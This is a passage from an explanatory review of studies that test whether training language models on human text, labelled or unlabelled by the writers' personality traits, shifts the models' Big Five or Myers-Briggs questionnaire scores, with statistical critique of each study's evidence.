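They measured success as the chance that the program would rate a random high scorer above a random low scorer, so guessing would score 0.5. For the student essays, the best result was 0.60, which came from simply telling the model the traits that the program had predicted from the person's writing. When the researchers gave the model a different student's numbers, the result was 0.47 or 0.51, depending on the questions. The essays therefore seem to have given the model little, if any, of the writers' personalities. On posts from a forum about Myers-Briggs types, whose members often discuss their own type, the method reached 0.78.

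These results come from a program that analyzes the model's replies, not from the model's ability to fill in a questionnaire. This removes one of the main doubts about the earlier study. But such programs have difficulty detecting traits even in the students' own essays, so the replies may have shown a personality more clearly than the results suggest.

Rajput and colleagues have no comparable results for the text their models wrote. They considered having experts judge it but decided against the expense because the questionnaire results were so poor. The omission matters because the training taught the models to write essays, so any effect on personality would most likely appear in those essays. In *Stories of Your Life as Others*, Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026) criticise the field as a whole for relying on self-reports.

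Nobody appears to have published a reply to the study or an attempt to repeat it. According to LuxProvide, the published results are the first phase of the project, and in the second the team will use models with up to 70 billion weights and a separate model that scores the main model's output during training. Larger models usually follow personality instructions better, so giving the same test to an untuned 70-billion-weight model might provide the positive control the study lacked.

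## Why did training on labelled Facebook posts give strong trait scores?

Labelled training did little for models that learned from student essays. BIG5-CHAT got strong trait scores with it, mostly because the prompt named the trait and the model had already learned what the word meant. After supervised fine-tuning on the paper's 100,000 dialogues, Llama-3-8B averaged 4.8 on the 44-item BFI when Li and colleagues asked for a high level of a trait and 2.0 when they asked for a low one. Without that training, it averaged 4.7 and 2.0 when the prompt simply stated which level to show. The training text did add something, and it displayed the traits far more openly than student essays do, though much of that display came from programs rather than people.

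### From a Facebook post to a training dialogue

Li and colleagues started with PsychGenerator, a dataset of 846,304 Facebook posts, each scored on the Big Five traits. For each trait, they labelled the highest-scoring third of the posts "high" and the lowest-scoring third "low". They then trained five copies of Llama-3-8B, one per trait, which they call expert generators. Each training prompt named the trait and its level and gave the first five words of a post, and the expert learned to write the rest. One post in the high-openness group begins "who's got time to eat?" and continues "I'll just have a can of frosting."

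The experts learned to write like Facebook users, which made them poor at conversation. Left to themselves, they produced lines such as "rusted root at the lilac festival". So the researchers used them to steer Llama-3-70B, a larger model that could hold a conversation. At each point in a reply, both models give every possible next word a score, and the decoding rule adds half of the expert's score to the large model's:

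combined score = large model's score + 0.5 × expert's score

These scores are logarithms of probabilities (up to a constant), so adding them multiplies the probabilities. A word's combined weight is the large model's probability times the square root of the expert's. Suppose the large model gives "rest" a probability of 40% and "celebrate" 20%, while an expert in high extraversion gives them 4% and 36%. The weights are

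rest: 0.40 × √0.04 = 0.08

celebrate: 0.20 × √0.36 = 0.12

The program always picks the word with the highest combined score, which is now "celebrate". The large model still filters out nonsense, because a word it gives a very low probability keeps a low combined score even if the expert scores it highly.

The situations came from SODA, a collection of everyday dialogues that GPT-3.5 wrote. Li and colleagues took 10,000 of them and generated ten replies to each, one for the high and one for the low level of every trait. The human posts affected the final training text only indirectly, because the experts imitated the posts and then influenced the large model as it wrote the replies.

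The traits show clearly in the wording of the replies. High-neuroticism replies use words for negative emotions 2.9 times as often as low-neuroticism replies, and high-extraversion replies mention friends 3.8 times as often as low-extraversion replies. In the student essays, the correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words was only 0.18.

Two graduate students compared 200 replies from the dataset, which the experts had steered, with replies that Llama-3-70B wrote without the experts when its prompt named the trait and level. On average, they found the steered reply more expressive of the trait in 50.3% of cases and the other reply in 10.0%, and they called the rest a draw. For realism, the figures were 47.8% and 10.0%. The students weren't psychologists and agreed with each other only moderately. Still, this is the best evidence in the study that the Facebook posts contributed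 something, because the comparison removes the experts while still telling the model which trait and level to express.

### What the training added to an instruction

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B on the dialogues, using either SFT or DPO. They named the trait and level in the training prompt and again when they gave the models the questionnaires. The table shows the average score for the requested trait, first when they asked for a high level and then when they asked for a low one. They used the 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO.

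| Model and questionnaire | One-line instruction, no training | SFT | DPO | List of adjectives, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, BFI | 4.7 / 2.0 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 4.6 / 1.6 | 4.9 / 2.1 |
| 8B, IPIP-NEO | 4.5 / 2.1 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 4.7 / 2.3 | 4.7 / 1.5 |
| 70B, BFI | 5.0 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 1.4 | 5.0 / 1.0 |
| 70B, IPIP-NEO | 4.9 / 1.4 | 4.9 / 1.2 | 4.9 / 1.2 | 4.9 / 1.2 |

The gap between high and low trait scores was at most 0.3 points wider with training than with the one-line instruction, and on the IPIP-NEO the 8B model's gap was no wider. In the 70B model, the whole gain came from the low scores falling further, because the high scores had almost no room to rise.

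Some of the 8B model's scores changed more than the averages suggest, and not all of them improved. On the BFI, SFT lowered its agreeableness score from 2.4 to 1.2 when it was prompted for low agreeableness. Chat models learn to be polite, so a plain instruction may not be enough to make a small one cold. But the same training made the model less accurate when it was prompted for low extraversion, where its score rose from 1.9 to 2.7, and for low neuroticism, where it rose from 1.6 to 2.5. On the IPIP-NEO, the DPO model scored 3.8 when prompted for high neuroticism and 3.7 when prompted for low, compared with 4.2 and 2.6 with the instruction alone. Li and colleagues repeated each questionnaire five times, but that doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

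The last column of the table casts doubt on the claim that training works better than prompting. Its prompts described the person with a list of adjectives, such as "talkative", "assertive" and "energetic" for high extraversion. The gap between high and low scores was at least as large as after SFT in every row. Li and colleagues set these results aside because many of the adjectives also appear in the questionnaires, so the model might only be matching words. This overlap is a good reason not to treat the scores as proof that the model understands a trait. But if a list of adjectives can produce the same scores, high scores aren't evidence that a model needs training either.

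SFT did improve on the instruction in how the traits go together. Li and colleagues calculated the correlations between the five traits in 619,000 people's IPIP-NEO answers and measured how far each method's correlations were from the human ones. The distance was 2.10 for the instruction, 1.55 for SFT and 2.06 for DPO, where 0 would be a perfect match. A table of correlations between five traits has 20 entries off the diagonal, so the typical error per correlation is

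1.55 / √20 ≈ 0.35

after SFT, compared with 0.47 for the instruction. An error of 0.35 is still large on a scale from −1 to 1. The comparison is also lopsided, since the human figures describe hundreds of thousands of different people and the model's figures come from ten requested personalities.

SFT also reduced how much acting out a trait hurt the model's performance. When a prompt told the untrained 70B model to be highly neurotic, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 80.6% to 26.0%. After SFT, the model scored 76.0% when asked for the same trait. After DPO, it scored 15.2%, lower than the untrained model.

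These results can't be compared with the exact matches that Rajput and colleagues counted, because Li and colleagues asked for one trait at a time and the table gives a score only for that trait. If a request for high extraversion also made the model more agreeable and less neurotic, the model would keep its score here but fail a test of whole profiles. Li and colleagues list testing only single traits among the study's limitations.

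### Did anyone measure the posters' personalities?

To check the experts' output, Li and colleagues trained a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model for analysing text. It predicted whether Facebook posts were high or low on each trait with 93.8% accuracy. A new copy trained on the student essays was between 50% and 60% accurate on them, and training on both sets together didn't improve that. The difference probably comes from where each set's trait scores came from. The researchers attribute it to the essays being long and introspective and the posts brief and casual, but a sentence or two should tell a reader less about someone's personality than 20 minutes of writing.

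Li and colleagues credit the posts to the work of Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *PsychAdapter*, which describes a method for building trait scores into a language model. The people who wrote the training text for that method took no questionnaire for it. Instead, Vu and colleagues estimated the scores from the text itself, in two steps. They first built a program that predicts people's questionnaire scores from all the text each person wrote. (One of their sources for this step was Pennebaker and King's work on student essays.) The program measures how much a text draws on each of 2,000 topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together on Facebook, and calculates a weighted sum. The researchers then applied the same weights to single messages:

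estimated trait score = weights × topics in the message

This kind of score depends only on the words in the message. A classifier can predict it almost perfectly by learning the weight given to each word, without learning anything about the writer. If the Facebook posts were scored this way, the 93.8% measures how well the classifier reproduces the scoring program's output.

The two descriptions don't fully match. Vu and colleagues list 500,000 tweets and 681,288 blog posts, not 846,304 Facebook posts, and Li and colleagues say the scores belong to the people who wrote the posts. So the posters may have filled in a questionnaire after all. But one caption in the PsychAdapter paper calls the system "PsychGenerator", the name Li and colleagues use for the posts, so the system and the posts probably come from the same project. The accuracy also suggests that the scores were estimated, because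 a program is unlikely to predict people's own questionnaire answers that well from a single post.

If the scores were estimated from the text, a post would count as highly extraverted because it contains words that extraverts tend to use. A shy person's excited post about a party would go into the high group, and a sociable person's complaint about a broken computer might go into the low one. Keeping only the top and bottom thirds makes the contrast sharper. The label on a student essay describes the student, whatever the essay is about. This would explain why the posts could train such distinct experts when the essays gave researchers so little usable signal. The experts would also have learned the language that a program associates with extraversion, which is based on real people's questionnaires but leaves out everything about them that doesn't show in their vocabulary.

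The RoBERTa classifier and the experts learned from the same scores, which also weakens one of the checks on the experts. The classifier classified 80.4% of the experts' posts as showing the requested level, compared with 59.2% for GPT-4o-mini, which completed posts from the same five opening words, but the shared scores favoured the experts. The two graduate students hadn't learned from those scores, and they too found the experts' posts more expressive, in 79% of comparisons against 19% for GPT-4o-mini.

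### When the label is a number

In BIG5-CHAT, the label is an English word whose meaning the model learned in pretraining. PsychAdapter uses five numbers instead, which makes it a better test of what a model can learn from labelled text. Each number is the requested level of one trait, in standard deviations from the average, so (0, 0, 3, 0, 0) means very high extraversion and average levels of the other four traits.

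A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and in each layer it can draw on what it has computed for earlier words. PsychAdapter adds a dummy word at the start of the text. In every layer except the last, a small set of learned weights turns the five numbers into the dummy word's internal state, which the model can draw on when it processes the later words. Vu and colleagues trained these weights and a LoRA adapter with ordinary next-word prediction on tweets and the openings of blog posts, each paired with its estimated scores.

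A model doesn't learn in pretraining that a 3 in the third position means "outgoing", so it has to learn this from the posts. A version based on Google's Gemma-2B did learn it. Given the opening "I like to", it wrote "party and drink with my friends" when extraversion was set high, and wrote about reading books and playing computer games when it was set low.

Two psychologists with doctorates tested whether the traits were recognisable. For each trait, they read three groups of five short texts, which the model had written at a low, an average and a high setting, and matched each group to its setting. They were right 87.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This is stronger evidence than the RoBERTa classifier's results for the experts, because the psychologists had nothing to do with the word-based scores. Vanderbilt University's *Today's AI talks like nobody* (2026) gives the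 same accuracy and reports that the method has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

The settings were extreme, though. Low and high meant three standard deviations below or above the average, and on a bell curve only about one person in 740 scores that high. Vu and colleagues also tried five settings, 1.5 standard deviations apart, and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort the texts by setting. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This suggests that the strength of a trait can be adjusted to some extent, but the study doesn't show whether a reader could tell an ordinary extravert from an average person.

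Vu and colleagues judged only the model's text, not its answers to a personality questionnaire. Cho and colleagues tested both when they compared their own method, FATE-5, with others. Their rebuilt version of PsychAdapter was one of the trained methods that did badly on the questionnaires. FATE-5 learned from the same mixture of BIG5-CHAT and Reddit comments but takes in the scores differently. A small network turns the five requested scores into 64 learned vectors and places them in front of the prompt as if they were words. When FATE-5 practises on questionnaires, a request for 75 out of 100 on extraversion becomes a 4 on ordinary extraversion statements and a 2 on reverse-keyed ones. In a final DPO stage, the model learns to prefer replies that an AI judge rated as natural and close to the requested profile.

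The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. Accuracy is how often judges picked the speaker with more of a trait when two copies of the model talked to each other, so guessing would give 50%. Questionnaire error is on a 0 to 100 scale, and a model that always answered 50 would have an error of about 29.

| Method | Accuracy, AI judges | Accuracy, human raters | Naturalness, human raters (0–100) | Questionnaire error |
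|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores written in the prompt, no training | 63.7% | 73.3% | 74.4 | 20.7 |
| PsychAdapter, as rebuilt by Cho and colleagues | 77.0% | 71.2% | 53.6 | 28.8 |
| FATE-5 | 75.3% | 78.7% | 67.8 | 10.5 |

Cho and colleagues tested a rebuilt version of PsychAdapter, which showed its traits in conversational answers but not in numerical self-ratings. As they raised the requested score for one trait from 0 to 100, the model's questionnaire score for that trait correlated with the request at 0.67 when they phrased the questions conversationally, but at −0.10 when they demanded a single digit. Labelled text had taught the model to talk like an extravert but not to describe itself as one. The original might do better, because the rebuilt version fed the scores only into the middle layers and had no LoRA adapter.

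Prompting does well here too. Human raters found the prompted model the most natural, and its accuracy was within about five points of FATE-5's. The raters read only ten dialogues per method, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance. FATE-5's clearest advantage is on questionnaires, which it was also trained on, although its training didn't include the two used in the test.

*Beyond Discrete Personas* (2024) uses trait scores as a filter. Its dataset, Journal Intensive Conversations, starts from long journal entries that people posted on Reddit. A clustering program picks out each author's most representative entries, and instruction-trained models turn them into dialogues, so models again write the final text. The researchers then discard dialogues that stray too far from the author's average Big Five scores. The dataset preserves more of a person than BIG5-CHAT does, because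 its dialogues draw on events in someone's life as well as a manner of speaking. But dialogues can only be scored from their text, so the filter may favour ones that sound stereotypical.

### Separating the label from the text

One result in BIG5-CHAT helps to separate the two. Li and colleagues gave the 70B model ten example replies from the dataset instead of naming the trait in the prompt. The template they print describes these as replies by "people like you". On the BFI, the untrained model then averaged 4.1 with examples of high trait levels and 2.2 with examples of low ones. The examples clearly carried information about the traits, but the gap of 1.9 points was much smaller than the 3.4-point gap from a one-line label.

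The researchers then gave the same kind of examples to the model after SFT, and it averaged 4.2 and 2.1, a gap of 2.1 points. Training on the labelled dialogues had barely improved its ability to pick up a personality from examples. When the prompt named the trait, the trained model's gap was 3.7 points, so its strong scores depended on the label. Li and colleagues don't report how the trained models answered without a label or examples, which would have shown whether training had changed their default personality.

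When the label is a word the model already understands, it accounts for most of the effect on questionnaire scores. The human text matters more for how the model writes. The graduate students' preference for the steered replies supports this, and so does PsychAdapter, whose numeric labels get their meaning only from the training text. Even there, the model needs the labels to learn which posts belong together. Neither result shows that people's ordinary writing carries enough personality to train a model, because programs had already made the traits in the text easier to see.

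A direct test would change the labels but not the text, but Li et al., Vu et al. and Cho et al. report no such run. Cho et al. removed several parts of FATE-5 one at a time, including the questionnaire practice and the preference stage, but always gave the model correct scores. In PsychAdapter, shuffling the scores among the posts should remove all control over the traits in its output, and any remaining control would suggest a flaw in the test.

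With BIG5-CHAT, swapping the labels would be more informative than shuffling them. A team could train a model to reply coldly when prompted for high agreeableness and warmly when prompted for low, then give it the questionnaire with the same labels. If its answers under the high label still described a warm personality, they would depend on what the model had learned about the word "agreeableness" before fine-tuning. If they described a cold one, the dialogues would have overridden that earlier learning.

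The full dataset is balanced between high and low replies, so to remove the labels altogether, the team would have to train one copy of the model on the high replies and another on the low ones. They would then compare the two copies' answers to a questionnaire that doesn't name any trait.

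## Does text chosen for its writers' traits shift a model that never sees the labels?

In an early test of this, Karra and colleagues trained five copies of GPT-2, each on unlabelled answers by people who scored high on one trait. If text by extraverts makes a model more extraverted, each copy should have gained most on the trait its writers scored high on. The copies' scores did change, but the changes were almost the same whichever trait the researchers had selected for.

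### Five copies of GPT-2

After 20 training passes over the competition answers, each copy wrote 30 continuations of each of 50 personality statements. A zero-shot classifier, which can sort text into categories it wasn't trained on, then rated the continuations. For extraversion, it compared the claim "This response is characterized by extraversion" with the same claim about introversion, and the researchers converted the resulting probability to a score from 1 to 5. The table gives the scores, with each copy's own trait in bold.

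| Score | Before training | Agreeable writers | Conscientious writers | Extraverted writers | Emotionally stable writers | Open writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.41 | **3.33** | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.09 | 3.33 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.18 | 3.41 | **3.26** | 3.15 | 3.13 | 3.50 |
| Extraversion | 3.07 | 3.27 | 3.39 | **3.39** | 3.15 | 3.63 |
| Emotional stability | 3.15 | 3.35 | 3.26 | 3.27 | **3.23** | 3.42 |
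| Openness | 2.97 | 3.42 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.27 | **3.47** |

The changes in the model's scores did not consistently match the writers' traits. Text by extraverts raised extraversion from 3.07 to 3.39, but text by conscientious people had the same effect, and text by open people raised it to 3.63. The copy trained on text by emotionally stable people had the lowest emotional stability of the five copies.

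On average, a copy gained 0.18 points on the trait its writers were selected for and 0.16 on the other four. Selecting writers for a trait therefore added about 0.02 points.

The copies differ, but the differences don't look like five separate traits. The copy trained on text by open writers has the highest score in every row (tied for agreeableness), and the copy trained on text by emotionally stable writers has the lowest. The classifier's scores may reflect something general, such as how upbeat the text was. The training sets may also have overlapped, since the same person can score above 4 on several traits.

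Openness rose and agreeableness fell in all five copies, whichever text the researchers used. The five trait scores also moved closer together. They ranged from 2.97 to 3.41 before training, and their averages across the copies ranged from 3.26 to 3.37 afterwards. These shared changes would make sense if all the copies had mainly learned to write the same kind of text, answers to a test question.

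The experiment could have missed a real effect, though. One of the 50 statements is "I don't talk a lot", which GPT-2 continued with "I'm more of an introvert". A person filling in a questionnaire can disagree with a statement, but a writer who opens with one usually goes on to support it. Even a model that had learned to write like an extravert might continue this opening as an introvert would, because introverts are the people who write such things.

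The ratings also depend on how much of each response the classifier scores. Karra and colleagues compared ratings of GPT-2's whole responses with ratings of their first sentences. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of scores would have to move to match another and is 0 when the two are identical. The distance was 0.25 for agreeableness and 0.59 for openness. If training on short answers changed the length of GPT-2's responses, that alone could have changed the scores. Openness, the most sensitive trait, also rose most consistently.

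In a second method, the model did learn from the labels: the researchers trained GPT-2 to classify the answers as high or low on a trait, then used the altered weights to generate text. They tried five cut-offs between high and low. The extraversion score was 3.07 before training on extraversion labels, and 2.89, 3.19, 3.24, 2.90 and 3.25 afterwards. There was little reason to expect a steady rise, because a classifier has to recognise both introverts and extraverts, so this training doesn't favour writing like either.

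### Where a learned trait shows up

Karra and colleagues also compared GPT-2's output with its original training text, a collection of web pages called WebText. OpenAI never released WebText, so the researchers used a test set from the same source. They rated it in sentences or short paragraphs because whole documents nearly always scored close to 3. The table gives the Wasserstein distances between the ratings of WebText and those of GPT-2's output.

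| Trait | GPT-2 writing freely | GPT-2 continuing questionnaire statements |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Emotional stability | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Openness | 0.03 | 0.14 |

When GPT-2 wrote freely, its traits almost matched those of its training text, as expected from a model trained to predict that text. The match was worse for every trait when it continued questionnaire statements, and the gap for extraversion was 13 times as large.

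The researchers think the questionnaire gives a more accurate picture of GPT-2, because WebText is mostly factual and random output shows little personality. But the questionnaire's statements are about personality, so any model's continuation of "I am the life of the party" will probably sound more extraverted than a random sentence from the web. It would be fairer to find passages in WebText where people made similar remarks about themselves, and rate what they wrote next.

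A model reproduces the traits of its training text most closely when it writes more text of that kind, so the five fine-tuned copies were most likely to differ when answering questions like those in the competition. Karra and colleagues tested them only on the questionnaire statements, where GPT-2 had already differed most from its training data.

### Posts sorted by personality type

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Extroversion or Introversion?*, tried the same idea with newer models and far more text. They used the Myers-Briggs scheme, which sorts people into sixteen types by four either-or traits, such as extraversion or introversion. They drew 10,000 samples per type from existing collections of online posts labelled with the writer's type. To make an extraversion set, they combined the eight extraverted types, so that the other three traits stayed balanced. They then continued the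 pretraining of three chat models on the posts without the labels. The largest model was a 13-billion-weight Llama 2.

The models then took a 200-item Myers-Briggs questionnaire in five wordings. Their scores hardly changed, and continued pretraining was the weakest of the four methods tried. For three of the types, the researchers repeated the training with all the posts they had, which helped only marginally.

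Unlike the experiment with the Texas essays, this one had a working positive control. Telling Llama 2 which trait to show raised that trait's share of the score by 22 percentage points, and supervised fine-tuning on answers that GPT-3.5 had written in character raised it by 15. The questionnaire could therefore detect a change, but the posts produced little change.

The content of the text probably helps explain the difference. A printed sample of the posts includes someone working out how long a generation lasts, someone counting the calories in a recipe and someone who misread a username. GPT-3.5, by contrast, writes as an extravert who loves meeting new people, which is similar to a questionnaire item about having a wide social circle. The amount of text doesn't explain the difference, since each trait's set of posts had about 24 million tokens, 80 times as many as the set of GPT-3.5 answers.

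The supervised training was also stronger. It used LoRA with a learning rate 100 times as high and went through its text twice instead of once. LoRA is normally run at higher learning rates, so the difference in strength is smaller than the rates suggest, but these results don't show how far the posts would have moved the models under stronger training.

Showing a model the labels doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026), two small models fine-tuned on personality-labelled posts and dialogues were no better than the untuned versions at playing different personalities, although the three AI judges agreed too little for a firm conclusion.

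### Six communities on Twitter

Training a model on a group's text can change its answers to a questionnaire on the same subject. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, collected tweets about dieting and body image and used retweets to find six communities, from one that promotes eating disorders to one that condemns such promotion. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3 on up to 10,000 tweets from each community. The training prompts were requests such as "What would you tweet?" and didn't name the community. The researchers also mixed in 52,000 general examples so that the models could still follow instructions.

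The trained copies learned how their communities write. An annotator who knew these communities compared the copies' tweets with tweets from an untuned model that had 250 real tweets in its prompt, and judged the trained copy's tweet the better match in 248 of 300 cases.

The researchers then gave each copy a screening questionnaire for eating disorders. Part of it measures concern about weight and shape on a scale from 0 to 100.

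| Community | Weight concern score |
|---|---|
| Promotes eating disorders | 45.0 |
| Keto and other diets | 33.3 |
| Weight-loss drugs | 16.7 |
| Body image | 15.0 |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 13.3 |
| Opposes eating-disorder content | 13.3 |

The order is as expected, and no prompt specified which community the models should represent. These results are better evidence than Karra's or Chen's that training on unlabelled text can change a model's questionnaire answers.

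The individual answers are less convincing. The copy with the highest score answered that it worried about its weight a little *less* than other people. The copy trained on tweets about keto and other diets answered that it had never been on a diet. The copies from the communities for and against eating disorders both answered that they were "moderately afraid" of gaining weight. This answer is a warning sign under the researchers' own rule, but they counted it only for the copy from the community for eating disorders.

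The score averages five answers, so a one-step change in the answer about how important weight is changes the total by 6.7 points, twice the difference between the third community and the last. Chu and colleagues asked each question 50 times and took the most common answer, but they trained only one copy of Llama 3 per community and give no score for the untuned model.

Weight concern is also not a Big Five personality trait. The model was trained on thousands of tweets about wanting to be thin, which come close to answering the screener's questions. To learn whether it had also become more neurotic, the researchers would have had to ask about things the tweets didn't discuss.

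### Models of one person

Training a model on one person's writing reliably makes it better at imitating that person's style. *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2024) trained Llama 2 on the work of individual authors, including Virginia Woolf. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, fell by 7% on average on passages the model hadn't seen. The text it generated also came closer to the author's style. Hiding the names of people and places during training made little difference, so the model wasn't just learning the characters' names.

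People can be fooled by such imitations even when they know the person. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on the message histories of 12 people and had acquaintances chat with it for three minutes. The study had 114 participants.

| Who was chatting | Share of chats in which the acquaintance thought it was the person |
|---|---|
| Best prompted model, with sample messages and a memory of the person's life | 25% |
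| Fine-tuned model, no memory | 42% |
| Fine-tuned model with memory | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain. The prompted models were detectable because they sounded too polished and enthusiastic, as chatbots do. Losing those habits makes a model sound more like almost any person, so a higher pass rate doesn't show that it has acquired this person's traits.

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ten years of one volunteer's private messages, about 1.2 million tokens. Seven friends then ranked possible replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat. For opinions and preferences, looking up relevant old messages and putting them in the prompt helped more than fine-tuning.

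One question was whether the volunteer preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones. The volunteer chose big cities because of the people one meets there. The fine-tuned model replied that both had their appeal and asked what the other person thought. It had learned to be brief and casual but still avoided taking a side, as chatbots often do.

Strangers who had read only a short profile of the volunteer rated some of the models' replies above the real ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model can sound human without sounding like a particular person. Strangers asked to judge such a model's personality in a study could easily confuse the two.

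Neither of these two studies gave the person and the model the same personality questionnaire. Cho and Cheong came closest to testing traits, but they did so without changing the model's weights, instead learning a list of numbers for each writer. The program that turned the text into data for their trait ratings was built to recognise authors, so they had to rule out the possibility that the model was only copying style. They therefore rated the same replies with two programs unrelated to authorship. On the Myers-Briggs traits, the chance of ranking a random pair of people correctly was 0.78 with the original program and 0.69 and 0.79 with the other two. When the model used another person's numbers, the chance was 0.47 with the original program. Something besides style carried over, though Cho and Cheong warn that it may partly be topic or vocabulary.

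The effect was much weaker for the Big Five. For Reddit users with known scores, the correlation between their traits and those in the model's replies was 0.14 to 0.20, compared with 0.03 when the model had someone else's scores. With 120 people, chance could easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.18 on a single trait.

Traits are hard to transfer in this way because learning to predict someone's text mostly means learning other things about them, such as their interests and turns of phrase. A simple program could partly recover each Myers-Briggs trait from the learned numbers, but none of the ten main ways the numbers differed between people was significantly related to any trait.

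A model can also contain information about a trait without displaying it. *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026) describes earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues, who trained a separate language model on each person's Google search history. Similarities between certain words in a person's model helped predict that person's openness. This result uses the model to measure the person, and doesn't show whether the model itself would come across as open in a conversation.

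A direct test would train one model per person, give each person and their model the same questionnaire, and check whether people with higher scores have models with higher scores. A low average error wouldn't be enough, because a model can achieve it by staying close to the population average, without capturing how people differ. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models often did this when given people's text in the prompt.

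Twelve people would be too few for this. If the true correlation were 0.3, about what GPT models get when they judge Facebook users' personalities from their posts, a study would need around 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Finding that many people willing to hand over years of private messages would be harder than paying for the computing, since Shi and colleagues put the cost of an imitation at under five dollars.

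## Does further pretraining on unlabelled text change trait scores?

Further pretraining changes trait scores even when the text isn't sorted by its writers' personalities, but it is much harder to show that a model picked up a trait from the text. Wang and colleagues trained one model on eleven mixtures of text about different subjects, and most of the changes they found are small enough to be noise. Xing and colleagues trained four chat models on tweets and found much bigger changes, but mainly in one model, and that model's scores also changed a lot when it was trained on the comparison tweets.

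### Eleven mixtures of text

Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B before any training to follow instructions. They drew text from The Pile, a public collection of training documents, leaving out the parts known to contain copyrighted work. They used GPT-5 to suggest mixtures of the remaining sources to suit characters such as a legal analyst or a health adviser. Every mixture had about 68.6 million tokens, the size of the smallest source, a set of classic books. They trained each variant on its mixture for one pass.

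The researchers then gave the starting model and the eleven variants the 1,000-item version of the MPI.

| Training text | Open. | Consc. | Extra. | Agree. | Neuro. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.13 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 3.07 | 3.14 |
| Classic literature | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.16 | 3.03 | 2.75 |
| Classic literature, Wikipedia | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 3.06 |
| Court opinions | 2.77 | 3.10 | 2.96 | 2.86 | 2.85 |
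| Court opinions, philosophy | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.02 | 3.01 | 2.84 |
| Biomedical papers, grant abstracts | 3.05 | 3.06 | 3.13 | 3.05 | 3.03 |
| Biomedical papers, Wikipedia | 3.27 | 3.46 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 3.15 |
| Science preprints, philosophy, grant abstracts | 3.14 | 3.13 | 3.06 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Science preprints, mathematics | 2.95 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 3.14 | 2.98 |
| Stack Exchange, GitHub | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.91 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
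| Hacker News, GitHub | 2.93 | 3.13 | 2.91 | 3.11 | 2.87 |
| Enron emails, Stack Exchange, Hacker News | 2.84 | 3.22 | 3.10 | 3.08 | 2.99 |

Extraversion fell in all eleven variants, and neuroticism fell in ten. Variants that shared a source don't seem especially similar. For example, the variant trained only on court opinions had the lowest openness score, but openness was unchanged in the one trained on court opinions and philosophy.

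### How much of this is noise?

If the 1,000 statements are split evenly, each score averages about 200 answers. The answers have a standard deviation of around 1.3, so the standard error of a score is

1.3 / √200 ≈ 0.09

and the standard error of the difference between two models is about 0.13. A difference has to reach roughly 0.26 to count as significant by the usual standard. The table allows 55 comparisons with the starting model (eleven variants, five traits). Eighteen of them pass, and chance alone would produce about three. After a correction for making 55 comparisons, only two pass, and only just. Both are for extraversion, in the two variants that learned partly from GitHub.

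Eleven falls out of eleven sounds like stronger evidence than this. Coins would land that way once in 2,048 tries. But all eleven variants are compared with the same starting score, so if that one score was a little high by luck, every variant would seem to have fallen. Suppose that training had no effect and the twelve models differed only by chance. The starting model would then have the highest extraversion score one time in twelve. The chance that it would be either highest or lowest on at least one of the five traits is

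1 − (10/12)⁵ ≈ 60%

if the traits vary independently. A clean sweep on some trait is therefore unremarkable.

The size of the fall is better evidence than the count. The next table compares the starting model with the average variant and gives the standard deviation across variants.

| Trait | Starting model | Average variant | Spread among variants | Spread expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
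| Openness | 3.13 | 3.01 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 3.14 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Extraversion | 3.33 | 3.03 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 3.07 | 3.02 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Neuroticism | 3.14 | 2.92 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The average variant scores 0.30 points lower on extraversion than the starting model. The drop is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. But the variants differ from one another by little more than noise would produce, so the cause seems to be common to literature, law and programming. On openness and conscientiousness, the variants do differ by more than the expected noise, so those traits look like better candidates for an effect of the type of text.

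That still doesn't show that the text caused the difference. The expected noise covers only the choice of statements, not differences between training runs. Wang and colleagues report one run per mixture, so we can't tell how much of the 0.15 spread would appear if all eleven runs used court opinions. They also had no neutral comparison, such as a variant trained on a random slice of The Pile.

### A drift towards the middle

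The starting model scored above 3, the middle of the scale, on all five traits. The variants' average score was closer to 3 on every trait. On average, the starting model's scores were 0.18 points from 3 and the variants' scores were 0.11 points from 3, while random answers would produce scores 0.08 points from 3. Of the variants' 55 scores, 49 (89%) were between 2.8 and 3.2, compared with about 95% expected from random answers.

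Two variants have similar average scores, near 3, but they seem to have reached them differently, one through moderate answers and the other through scattered extreme ones. The answers of the variant trained on court opinions cluster towards the middle, with standard deviations between 1.07 and 1.13. The variant trained on biomedical papers and grant abstracts has standard deviations between 1.46 and 1.58, larger than the 1.41 that random answers would give.

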